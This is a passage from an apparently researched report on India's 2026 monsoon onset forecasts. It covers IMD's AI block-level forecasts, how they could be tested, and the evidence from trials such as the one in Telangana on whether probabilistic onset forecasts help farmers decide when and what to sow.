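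Rainfall also varied greatly between regions. Odisha ended the season 30 percent above normal (Sharma, 2026, *Monsoon-2026*), while Meghalaya, in the northeast, was 60 percent below (Dayanidhi, 2026, *Monsoon 2026 report card*). Odisha shows why a forecast of the season's rainfall cannot replace a forecast of the monsoon's arrival. Its farmers had a wet season even though the year was dry for India overall, but the monsoon had still not reached parts of the state on 19 June.

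### When the block forecasts began

The date of IMD's first block-level forecast is unclear. When the system launched on 12 May, Informist reported that it could produce a forecast every Wednesday, so the first could have come out on 13 May. But Mohapatra had promised that the dates for other states would be released on the day IMD declared onset over Kerala. IMD did so on Thursday, 4 June, which suggests that the forecasts started then or soon after. The first regular Wednesday forecast after onset would have been due on 10 June.

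The starting date affects how useful the forecasts could have been. A four-week forecast issued on 13 May would have ended on 10 June, when the monsoon had reached at most a small part of the covered area. It would have been useful mainly for telling farmers not to expect the monsoon yet. A forecast issued on 10 June would have run until 8 July, one day before the monsoon covered the whole country, so its range would have included nearly all the remaining arrivals.

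The starting date also determines whether the error in the Kerala forecast could have affected the AI system. If IMD waited for onset over Kerala before issuing block forecasts, farmers who expected them in late May had to wait about nine days longer. If IMD issued them in May, and the system counts only rain that falls after onset over Kerala, it needed an assumed date for that onset, and using 26 May would have made the early probabilities too high. IMD has not said whether the system works this way.

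### The missing results

None of the block probabilities for May, June or July appear in IMD's press releases, government statements to parliament or news coverage of the season. IMD's newsletter for April to June runs to 19 pages and covers events as small as school visits, but does not mention the block-level forecasts. On 24 June, IMD's Nagpur office, an agricultural university and the state agriculture department held an online meeting about the monsoon and farm preparations in Vidarbha, the region around Nagpur. The talk the newsletter describes was about the forecast for the whole season, although the monsoon's arrival was more urgent for farmers who had not yet sown.

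The August statement to parliament has a similar gap. It says that IMD provides rainfall figures at district and block level, and that each week it gives the agriculture ministry's crop monitoring group a rainfall forecast for the next two weeks. The block figures more likely come from the rainfall monitoring scheme that IMD began in 2025 than from the AI forecast. The two-week forecast covers half the AI system's range.

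After the season, the India Meteorological Department (IMD) held a press conference, which it lists as *Virtual Press Conference on Performance of Southwest Monsoon 2026* (2026). Vikaspedia's summary of the end-of-season statement covers the accuracy of the rainfall, El Niño and Kerala forecasts. A fuller assessment may still come. IMD's 17-chapter report on the 2025 monsoon checked its forecasts from a few hours to a whole season ahead, and a similar report on 2026 would be a natural place to publish the block-level results.

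IMD may reasonably want to check a new product before it publishes scores, so its silence is not evidence that the forecasts were poor. But without a public archive like the one the Chicago-led team kept in 2025, a favourable score from IMD would be harder to verify.

### One forecast from issue to outcome

IMD did publish its ordinary short-term forecasts of the monsoon's advance. On 17 June, and again on 19 June, it forecast that the monsoon would enter more of Telangana and part of Chhattisgarh around 23 June. By 30 June the monsoon covered all of southern India, including Telangana. The next advance in Telangana therefore came between 19 and 30 June, so the forecast was at most about a week off. The newsletter's text doesn't give a more exact date, but its map of the advance may.

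This forecast, which looked only six days ahead and did not come from the AI system, is still a useful standard for judging that system. By 17 June, anyone who followed IMD's press releases knew that the monsoon was not expected in Chhattisgarh for almost another week. A block forecast issued that day would have added little unless it covered late June and July.

The officials' warning of 11 June is more encouraging. They expected below-average rain for two weeks, especially in central and northern India, and central India ended June with half its normal rainfall. The monthly total fits the warning, though it doesn't prove that those two weeks were dry everywhere. IMD's block-level system uses the extended range forecast as one of its inputs. If that forecast showed a dry fortnight, the system had enough information to predict a late arrival, but it is not known whether its probabilities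 reflected this.

### How to test the 2026 forecasts

IMD could check the forecasts by comparing the probabilities it issued each Wednesday with daily rainfall for each block, data it already has. The five Wednesdays from 10 June to 8 July give 15,980 forecasts, one per week for each of 3,196 blocks.

For example, in a block in Uttar Pradesh where lasting rain began on 30 June, the onset fell in the fourth week of the 3 June forecast, the third week of the 10 June forecast, and the second and first weeks, respectively, of the next two. With each new forecast, a useful system would have raised the probability of onset in the week of 30 June and lowered it for earlier weeks as they stayed dry.

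The test would then compare each forecast with the evolving-expectations model as a baseline. The figures below are invented, for a forecast issued on 10 June:

| Week | Evolving-expectations model | Block forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 11–17 June | 15% | 5% |
| 18–24 June | 40% | 20% |
| 25 June–1 July | 30% | 40% |
| 2–8 July | 10% | 25% |
| Later | 5% | 10% |

With onset on 30 June, the baseline's Brier score is 0.685 and the block forecast's is 0.475, an improvement of 31 percent. The block forecast gave the correct week only a 40 percent chance, but it correctly indicated that the monsoon was running late. Repeating the calculation for every block and every Wednesday would show whether the AI system did this consistently, and how far in advance.

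The dry spells of 2026 would make the forecasts harder to test than the map of the monsoon's advance suggests. In the week ending 15 July, rainfall across the country was 51.1 percent below normal, Hindustan Times reports. Some blocks where the monsoon officially arrived in late June may therefore have had a false start, with lasting rain only in late July. A forecast that correctly predicted the first wet spell would have been wrong about when lasting rain began in those blocks, so IMD should score the forecasts against local rainfall as well as its declared dates.

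Even a full test would show only how the system handled one slow June, since most of the 15,980 forecasts concern the same delay.

Outside researchers could run the same test if they had the forecasts. They can't get them from IMD's public archive of national weather bulletins, which on 28 September went back only to 29 August. State governments and app developers may have saved copies if they collected the block forecasts each week through the agriculture ministry's interfaces.

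### Criticism of IMD

The day after onset over Kerala, an editorial in Deccan Chronicle called the missed date IMD's second failure since it began these forecasts 21 years earlier. The first was in 2015, which became a drought year. The editorial described the late onset as a sign that the 2026 season could be dry too.

It did turn out dry, but the onset date is poor evidence for such a prediction. Skymet's Sharma wrote the same day that the date does not directly correlate with the monsoon's later progress or the season's rainfall. He considered 4 June timely because it was well within the normal variation. In 2009 the monsoon reached Kerala nine days early, and India then had one of its worst droughts in decades.

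In July, Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) argued in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* that if a forecast can be nine days off for a whole state, the error must be larger for a single farmer's sowing decision. They wrote that farmers on the roughly half of India's cultivated land that depends on rain alone may have to buy seed and sow again after such an error.

Their general point is sound, but we can infer little about the block-level system from the size of the Kerala error. IMD issued the Kerala date once, from a statistical model that uses no weather data from after mid-May. It can update the block forecasts every week, and a farmer deciding whether to sow on 25 June would use the latest one. The block-level system could have been much more accurate than the Kerala forecast, or it could have failed for unrelated reasons.

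A third criticism was premature. On 30 July, Banerjee (2026) argued in *When The Forecast Failed* that rainfall had stayed near normal despite the warnings of a weak season. July's rainfall was near normal, but the total for June and July was about 12 percent below average, based on the monthly figures above. The season ended with almost the same shortfall, which was within IMD's forecast range.

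### The government's defence

In parliament on 5 August, Singh said that IMD's forecasts of El Niño and below-normal rain had given ministries and state governments advance guidance for their preparations, IANS reported. *Around 200 districts flagged for El Nino impact* (Shagun, 2026) gives this some support. It reports that the weak outlook prompted the agriculture ministry to set out to update contingency plans, some about ten years old, for 150 to 200 vulnerable districts. The plans covered crop choices, irrigation and imports.

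The dry monsoon season that followed made those preparations worthwhile, but it does not show how much they helped. Business Standard reports that by the end of June, farmers had sown nearly 21 percent less land than a year earlier. Some may have waited because of a forecast, but the lack of rain is enough to explain the delay.

Singh's account was about the seasonal forecast, which is separate from the new AI models. Neither the government's success in forecasting the season's rainfall nor the missed Kerala forecast therefore shows how well the block-level system performed.

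## What can a farmer do with a probability of onset, and does it help?

A farmer can use the chance of onset to decide when to sow, what to plant, how much to spend and whether to look for other work. In a randomised trial in Telangana, farmers who received an onset forecast changed several of these decisions, and their households spent a little more on food. That forecast came from an older method, unrelated to the 2025 and 2026 AI systems. Many farmers reported acting on the 2025 messages, but no published trial shows how much they gained.

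### Decisions that depend on onset

A farmer has to rent land, buy seed, borrow money and choose between crops weeks before the rain, but sowing can wait until the last few days. Jina, one of the economists behind the 2025 programme, warned in a University of Chicago article that once the rain starts it can be too late to change crops, plant more land or skip the season. A forecast for weeks three and four can help with those choices, while the forecast for the coming week is more useful for timing the sowing.

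A late monsoon hurts some crops more than others. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) compared district harvests from 1997 to 2022 and estimated that a three-week delay lowers rice yields by 2 to 3.4 percent and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6 percent. Delay lowered yields even after they accounted for the season's total rainfall. A farmer who expects a late start therefore has reason to plant less cotton, spend less on the farm or take paid work elsewhere. These figures are district averages, and a farmer whose seedlings die after a false start can lose far more.

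### When is it worth sowing?

Suppose that sowing now, rather than waiting, gains a farmer 3,000 rupees an acre if the rains hold and loses 6,000 if they fail. If p is the chance of failure, the average gain is

3,000 × (1 − p) − 6,000 × p = 3,000 − 9,000p

Sowing now produces an average gain only if p, the chance of failure, is below one third. The average gain is 750 rupees an acre when p is 25 percent, but it becomes a loss of 600 rupees an acre when p is 40 percent.

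An average is a poor guide for someone who cannot afford the bad outcome. Economists often allow for this by assuming that people value the logarithm of their money, so that losing half of it hurts as much as doubling it helps. Under that assumption, the highest acceptable chance of failure depends on how much money the farmer has to live on. For a farmer with one acre:

| Money available | Left if the crop fails | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
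|---|---|---|
| 7,000 rupees | 1,000 rupees | 15% |
| 10,000 rupees | 4,000 rupees | 22% |
| 20,000 rupees | 14,000 rupees | 28% |
| 100,000 rupees | 94,000 rupees | 32% |

If the chance of failure is 25 percent, a farmer with 100,000 rupees should sow and one with 10,000 should wait, even though they farm the same soil and have the same forecast. Irrigation, drought-tolerant seed or a relative with a salary would also raise the risk a farmer can accept.

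A farmer can't read the risk of a failed sowing directly from an onset forecast. If lasting rain has a 75 percent chance of starting next week, the other 25 percent includes both harmless and ruinous outcomes. Seed in dry soil may survive a short delay, but a false start can make it sprout and then die in the dry spell that follows. The farmer has to judge how much of that 25 percent is dangerous, which depends on the soil, the crop and whether rain has already fallen.

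### Why send probabilities?

The 2025 team gave farmers probabilities instead of simply telling them to sow or wait. Aitken and colleagues argue that probabilities serve farmers better because the forecaster doesn't know each farmer's circumstances. They rely on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that simplifying accurate information never helps someone who uses it correctly, and may harm them.

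Suppose the farmers with 10,000 and 100,000 rupees face a chance of failure that is equally often 10, 25 or 40 percent. A forecaster who says "sow" whenever that chance is below one third gives the same message at 10 and 25 percent. Failure follows that message 17.5 percent of the time, which is within the poorer farmer's limit of 22 percent. That farmer therefore sows even when the risk is 25 percent, which is above the limit.

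A more cautious forecaster might say "sow" only at 10 percent. "Wait" then covers both 25 and 40 percent, an average of 32.5 percent, which is just above the richer farmer's limit. The richer farmer therefore waits even at 25 percent and gives up an average gain of 750 rupees. No single cut-off suits both farmers, but if they are given the probability, each can apply their own limit.

This argument depends on the probabilities being calibrated and on farmers understanding them. A farmer who treats a 60 percent chance as a certainty might do better with a plain recommendation. The 2025 team simplified its forecasts by summarising them as a most likely period, usually two weeks long. A 44 percent chance of onset in the first week and 22 percent in the second become 66 percent for the fortnight. The combined figure is easier to understand but less useful to a farmer deciding whether to sow on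 Monday.

### Why must a forecast beat what farmers already know?

Some farmers will weigh a forecast against their own knowledge. Others will assume the experts have already taken that knowledge into account and adopt the forecast's probabilities unchanged. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can harm the second group.

Suppose that the chance of failure is 5 percent in half of all years and 45 percent in the rest, and that a farmer can tell which kind of year it is. A forecaster who can't tell says 25 percent every year, which is correct on average. A farmer who trusts the forecast sows early every year and gains an average of 750 rupees an acre. A farmer who relies on their own knowledge sows early only in the low-risk years, gains 2,550 rupees an acre in each of those, and averages 1,275 over all years, which is 525 rupees more than the farmer who trusts the forecast.

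This is why the team required its forecasts to outperform the evolving-expectations model, which accounts for the rain not having started yet. Under the theory, if a calibrated forecast includes all the information farmers believe they share with the forecaster, no farmer is worse off on average for receiving it. At least some farmers will be better off if the forecast also gives them new information and they face a wide enough range of decisions.

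Two other assumptions fit the 2025 programme less well. The theory assumes that the forecaster decides whether to send a forecast before seeing what it predicts. The programme did not send every forecast it produced, so those that farmers received may have been less well calibrated than the full set. The theory also assumes that one farmer's decision doesn't affect another's income. This is doubtful with 38 million recipients, because if many farmers in a region plant cotton in response to a forecast, the price of cotton could fall.

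### Why changed decisions can be a better test than yields

A forecast can be useful to a farmer even if it lowers the farmer's income. Aitken and colleagues give an example. Without insurance, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which happens one year in ten. With insurance, the farmer earns 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. The farmer is risk-averse and values each outcome at the square root of the income.

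A forecast now warns of a 50 percent drought risk in one year out of five and correctly rules out drought in the other four:

| | No forecast | With forecast |
|---|---|---|
| When the farmer buys insurance | Never | Only after a warning |
| Average income | 90 | 89.7 |
| Average value to the farmer | 9.0 | 9.3 |

The farmer is better off because the insurance prevents the worst outcome, but the forecast would appear harmful in a study that measured only income.

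Results from a single season can also be misleading. If a forecast correctly gives a flood an 80 percent chance and the flood doesn't come, farmers who took precautions will have spent money for nothing. Adding more farmers to the study wouldn't help, because they all had the same weather. Researchers would need to combine results from many years and regions.

Aitken and colleagues therefore propose counting the farmers who change their plans because of a forecast. If farmers understand a calibrated forecast that includes what they already know, they will change their plans only when they expect to gain. The number who do so in one season is a minimum estimate of how many benefit in the long run, because others may benefit only in a different kind of year. Decisions are also easier to measure than profits, which depend on pests, prices and floods as well.

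Counting changed decisions is an unreliable test of whether a forecast helps if farmers misunderstand it. A farmer who reads a 40 percent chance of onset as a signal to sow at once has changed a decision, but may lose the crop. The count is convincing only with evidence that farmers understood the forecast and that the forecast was calibrated. Even then, it doesn't show how large the benefit was.

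### The Telangana trial

The best evidence that onset forecasts change decisions comes from the trial by Burlig and colleagues in the 2022 season. They chose 250 villages with little irrigation in two districts of Telangana and assigned them at random:

| Group | Villages | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Offered the forecast | 100 | 497 |
| Offered insurance against a late monsoon | 50 | 248 |
| Offered neither | 100 | 495 |

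The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, which uses climate data from the months before the monsoon to predict onset about 40 days ahead. In a test on 50 past years, the method predicted onset to within a week in 37. For 2022 it predicted onset between 11 and 19 June, then a dry spell, then continuous rain after 29 June. Rain gauges near the villages recorded roughly that pattern.

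The researchers first asked farmers when they expected the monsoon. Each farmer spread ten beans over a calendar divided into periods of about two weeks, putting more beans on the periods they thought more likely. Some farmers expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others. When the researchers returned, the expectations of farmers offered the forecast were 26 percent, or about two and a half days, closer to the actual date.

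The forecast was for an average year, so it was bad news for farmers who had expected an early monsoon and good news for those who had expected a late one. The researchers split the farmers into three equal groups by expectation and compared each with similar farmers who received no forecast:

| Effect of the forecast | Had expected an early monsoon | Had expected an average one | Had expected a late one |
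|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% | −3% | +21% |
| Share growing a cash crop | +1.5 points | +4.5 points | +17 points |
| Total farm spending | −9% | −4% | +31% |
| Farm profit | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 |

The optimists cut back and the pessimists expanded, as the theory predicts. The clearest effects were that optimists farmed less land, while pessimists spent more and grew more cash crops. The other changes could more easily be due to chance, and no change in the middle group was statistically distinguishable from zero. Optimists also seemed to turn to business outside farming and pessimists away from it, but these estimates were imprecise.

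Profits did not rise in any group. Floods hit Telangana that July, and more than half the farmers reported losses from flooding or storms. Among farmers without such losses, pessimists who received the forecast produced 57 percent more than similar farmers who did not receive it, though the gain in profit was too uncertain to confirm. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

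Food consumption rose by 7 percent, or 87 US cents per person over 30 days. An index of food, other spending, assets, livestock and savings rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Both effects are only just statistically significant. But the researchers measured five kinds of welfare, which made it more likely that at least one would appear to improve by chance. After they corrected for this, the evidence on food was weak, while the main changes in land, crops and spending remained significant.

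The trial therefore gives much stronger evidence that farmers acted on the forecast than that they became better off. The paper's estimate of savings was positive but could easily be due to chance, although a University of Chicago article reports "substantial savings and losses averted".

The setting was also unusually favourable. Staff of a research institute that farmers had known for decades delivered the forecast in person and explained its past accuracy. They gave a range of dates rather than a probability for each week. The farmers cultivated about two hectares on average, twice the typical landholding in the state, and so may have been better able to adjust.

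The trial also used a looser idea of onset than the 2025 programme did. It counted mid-June rain as the monsoon's arrival, although a dry spell followed. If that spell was dry enough, the Moron–Robertson definition would put local onset around the end of June instead.

### Other trials of forecasts

The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) reviews six randomised trials of weather forecasts for farmers, including the one in Telangana. Farmers changed their behaviour in five of the trials. In Pakistan, for example, they were less likely to irrigate or spray pesticides when forecasts predicted heavy rain. Four trials that measured profits or cost savings found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer.

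The exception was in Maharashtra, where farmers received up to a hundred text messages a month that mixed weather with market prices and crop advice. The reviewers suggest that farmers overlooked the forecasts among the other information. The same could happen to onset forecasts if a service adds them to an already busy stream of messages.

Most of these trials tested forecasts for the next few days, which help with spraying and irrigation more than with choosing a crop. The reviewers work in the same University of Chicago lab as some of the people who made the 2025 forecasts.

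### What farmers did with the 2025 messages

The government surveyed farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar through its telephone advice centres. Between 31 and 52 percent said they had adjusted their planting decisions, including when to sow and how to prepare their land, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*. *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, a registry entry by Precision Development (PxD), lists 7,275 farmers selected for the survey in Madhya Pradesh and 4,050 in Bihar.

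These figures probably overstate the forecast's effect. The survey had no comparison group, and farmers adjust their sowing every year depending on the rain. People may also tell a government caller that a government service was useful even if it wasn't. If the percentages cover only farmers who remembered the message, the share among all recipients would be lower.

An experiment in Odisha could give better evidence. The state government's voice-call system could not handle every block at once, so the government chose 57 at random to receive recorded forecasts from 22 May to 16 June. Farmers in about 60 other blocks received only the text messages. Researchers then asked about 1,000 farmers in each group what they remembered, when they planted and whether they lost crops.

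The registration for *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025) lists no results. It dates from October 2025, two months after the first interviews, so it offers less protection against choosing outcomes after seeing the data. The experiment also measures only what a voice call adds to a text message, so the forecasts could have helped both groups even if the two behaved alike.

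A 2024 pilot in Telangana texted the Potsdam forecast to 850,000 farmers, reaching 30 percent of farmers in some areas and 90 percent in others, according to PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024*. Comparing these areas could show whether farmers learn from their neighbours' messages. The findings published so far are about satisfaction. PxD's *Scaling Insights* reports that 89 percent of 339 surveyed recipients wanted forecasts again.

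Kremer, who also co-founded Precision Development, said the 2025 programme had probably generated more than $100 for farmers per dollar spent. The programme cost about 2.7 US cents per farmer, including the forecasts and message testing, so farmers would have to gain an average of only about $2.70 each. If one farmer in 20 benefited, each of those would have to gain about $54. That is plausible given the earlier trials, but nobody has published a measurement of the 2025 gains.

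### Do farmers understand the probabilities?

The 2025 team used focus groups to draft its messages, then sent different versions to see which worked best. Aitken and colleagues say that people can use probabilities, but that their understanding depends on the wording and context. The 2025 team has not published comprehension scores for the final messages. Agri Times lists five message languages (Hindi, Odia, Marathi, Bangla and Punjabi), while Marcou gives 13.

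Trust is harder to test than comprehension because each farm has only one onset a year. If a well-calibrated forecast gives a 70 percent chance of onset in a certain fortnight, three farmers in ten will see the onset fall outside it the first time they use the forecast. They may then stop paying attention. *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025) reports an experiment on how farmers form beliefs about the accuracy of forecasts of up to 15 days.

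*Weather Forecasts, Advisory and Farmer Belief Formation*, a field trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, compares probabilities with simple predictions more directly. It assigns villages to receive one or the other, with or without farming advice, and includes a group that gets neither. If farmers given probabilities engaged less with the service than those given simple predictions, that would need to be weighed against the theoretical case for probabilities.

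### Objections to sending forecasts

A wrong forecast could do more damage than farmers' own wrong guesses, because it misleads everyone in an area at once. In Telangana, farmers' expectations differed by weeks, so in any year some were roughly right. In 2025, farmers across about 100 blocks received the same probabilities. If they all sowed early and the rain stopped, they would need new seed in the same week.

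Weekly updates reduce this risk, and so do differences in farmers' limits, because they lead farmers to act at different times. Withholding forecasts also costs farmers income. In the earlier example, a farmer who waits when the rains would have held misses a gain of 3,000 rupees an acre.

Insurance could cover part of the remaining risk. In the Telangana trial, insurance paid up to about $190 if the monsoon was at least 30 days late, with smaller payments from 15 days. It led farmers who expected an early or average monsoon to invest more. But farmers who expected a later monsoon were keener to buy it. An insurer that sold policies after a forecast of a late onset would attract mostly customers likely to claim, so it would have to sell before the forecast or adjust the price.

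Text messages also miss many people. The surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar drew on a government payment scheme for landowning farmers, which leaves out tenants and labourers. Radio and voice calls can reach people who don't own a smartphone or can't read. Neighbours may also help. In Pakistan, farmers who received no forecast adjusted their behaviour when more people around them did. But in Telangana, Burlig and colleagues found no sign that the forecast changed the expectations of farmers in the same villages who weren't given it.

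Poor farmers may understand a forecast but lack the seed or credit to act on it. In Telangana, pessimistic farmers who received good news spent an extra $442 on average, which many farmers could not borrow. Farmers can respond to bad news without a loan, by delaying sowing or planting less land. Forecasts alone may therefore help poorer farmers avoid losses more than they help them profit from a good season.

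Advisers can help farmers use a probability, which addresses a last objection, that farmers need advice more than numbers. For example, an adviser can explain which varieties still suit a late start and leave the choice to the farmer. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025), a trial of phone-based advice among 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha, found that crop loss became much less likely and yields rose modestly. The Innovation Commission puts the gain in profit at $4.50 to $13 per farmer on average, and at $30 to $47 in areas with too much rain. But advice has to be local to be useful, and a message that recommends one crop for a whole district again treats all farmers alike.

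### Does the 2025 testing apply to IMD's forecasts?

Some of the lessons should carry over to IMD's 2026 system. Farmers who disregard rain in April and May will probably still do so when a different institution issues the forecast. Any probability forecast also needs its wording tested before it is sent to millions of people.

The messages themselves may not transfer so easily. In Telangana, farmers could receive IMD's forecasts over WhatsApp as text, voice notes and images in the local language, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*. Neither Telangana nor Gujarat was among the 13 states in the 2025 programme, and their main languages, Telugu and Gujarati, are not among the five that Agri Times lists. An image or voice note can also explain more than a text message, so testing how well people understand one format is weak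 evidence of how well they would understand another.

IMD also has less control over the wording. Its forecasts can reach farmers through many intermediaries, any of which may shorten "a 55 percent chance next week" to "the monsoon arrives next week". IMD would have to survey farmers reached by each route to find out what they understood.

The theoretical case for the 2025 forecasts also rests on evidence that they were calibrated and better than what farmers already knew. IMD has not published evidence of either for its block forecasts, so counting the farmers who changed their plans in 2026 would not show that they were right to. A state could measure the effect on harvests and income by starting delivery in randomly chosen blocks, as Odisha did with its voice calls. It would need to compare those blocks with others that had not yet received the forecast in any form to measure the effect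 of the forecast itself.
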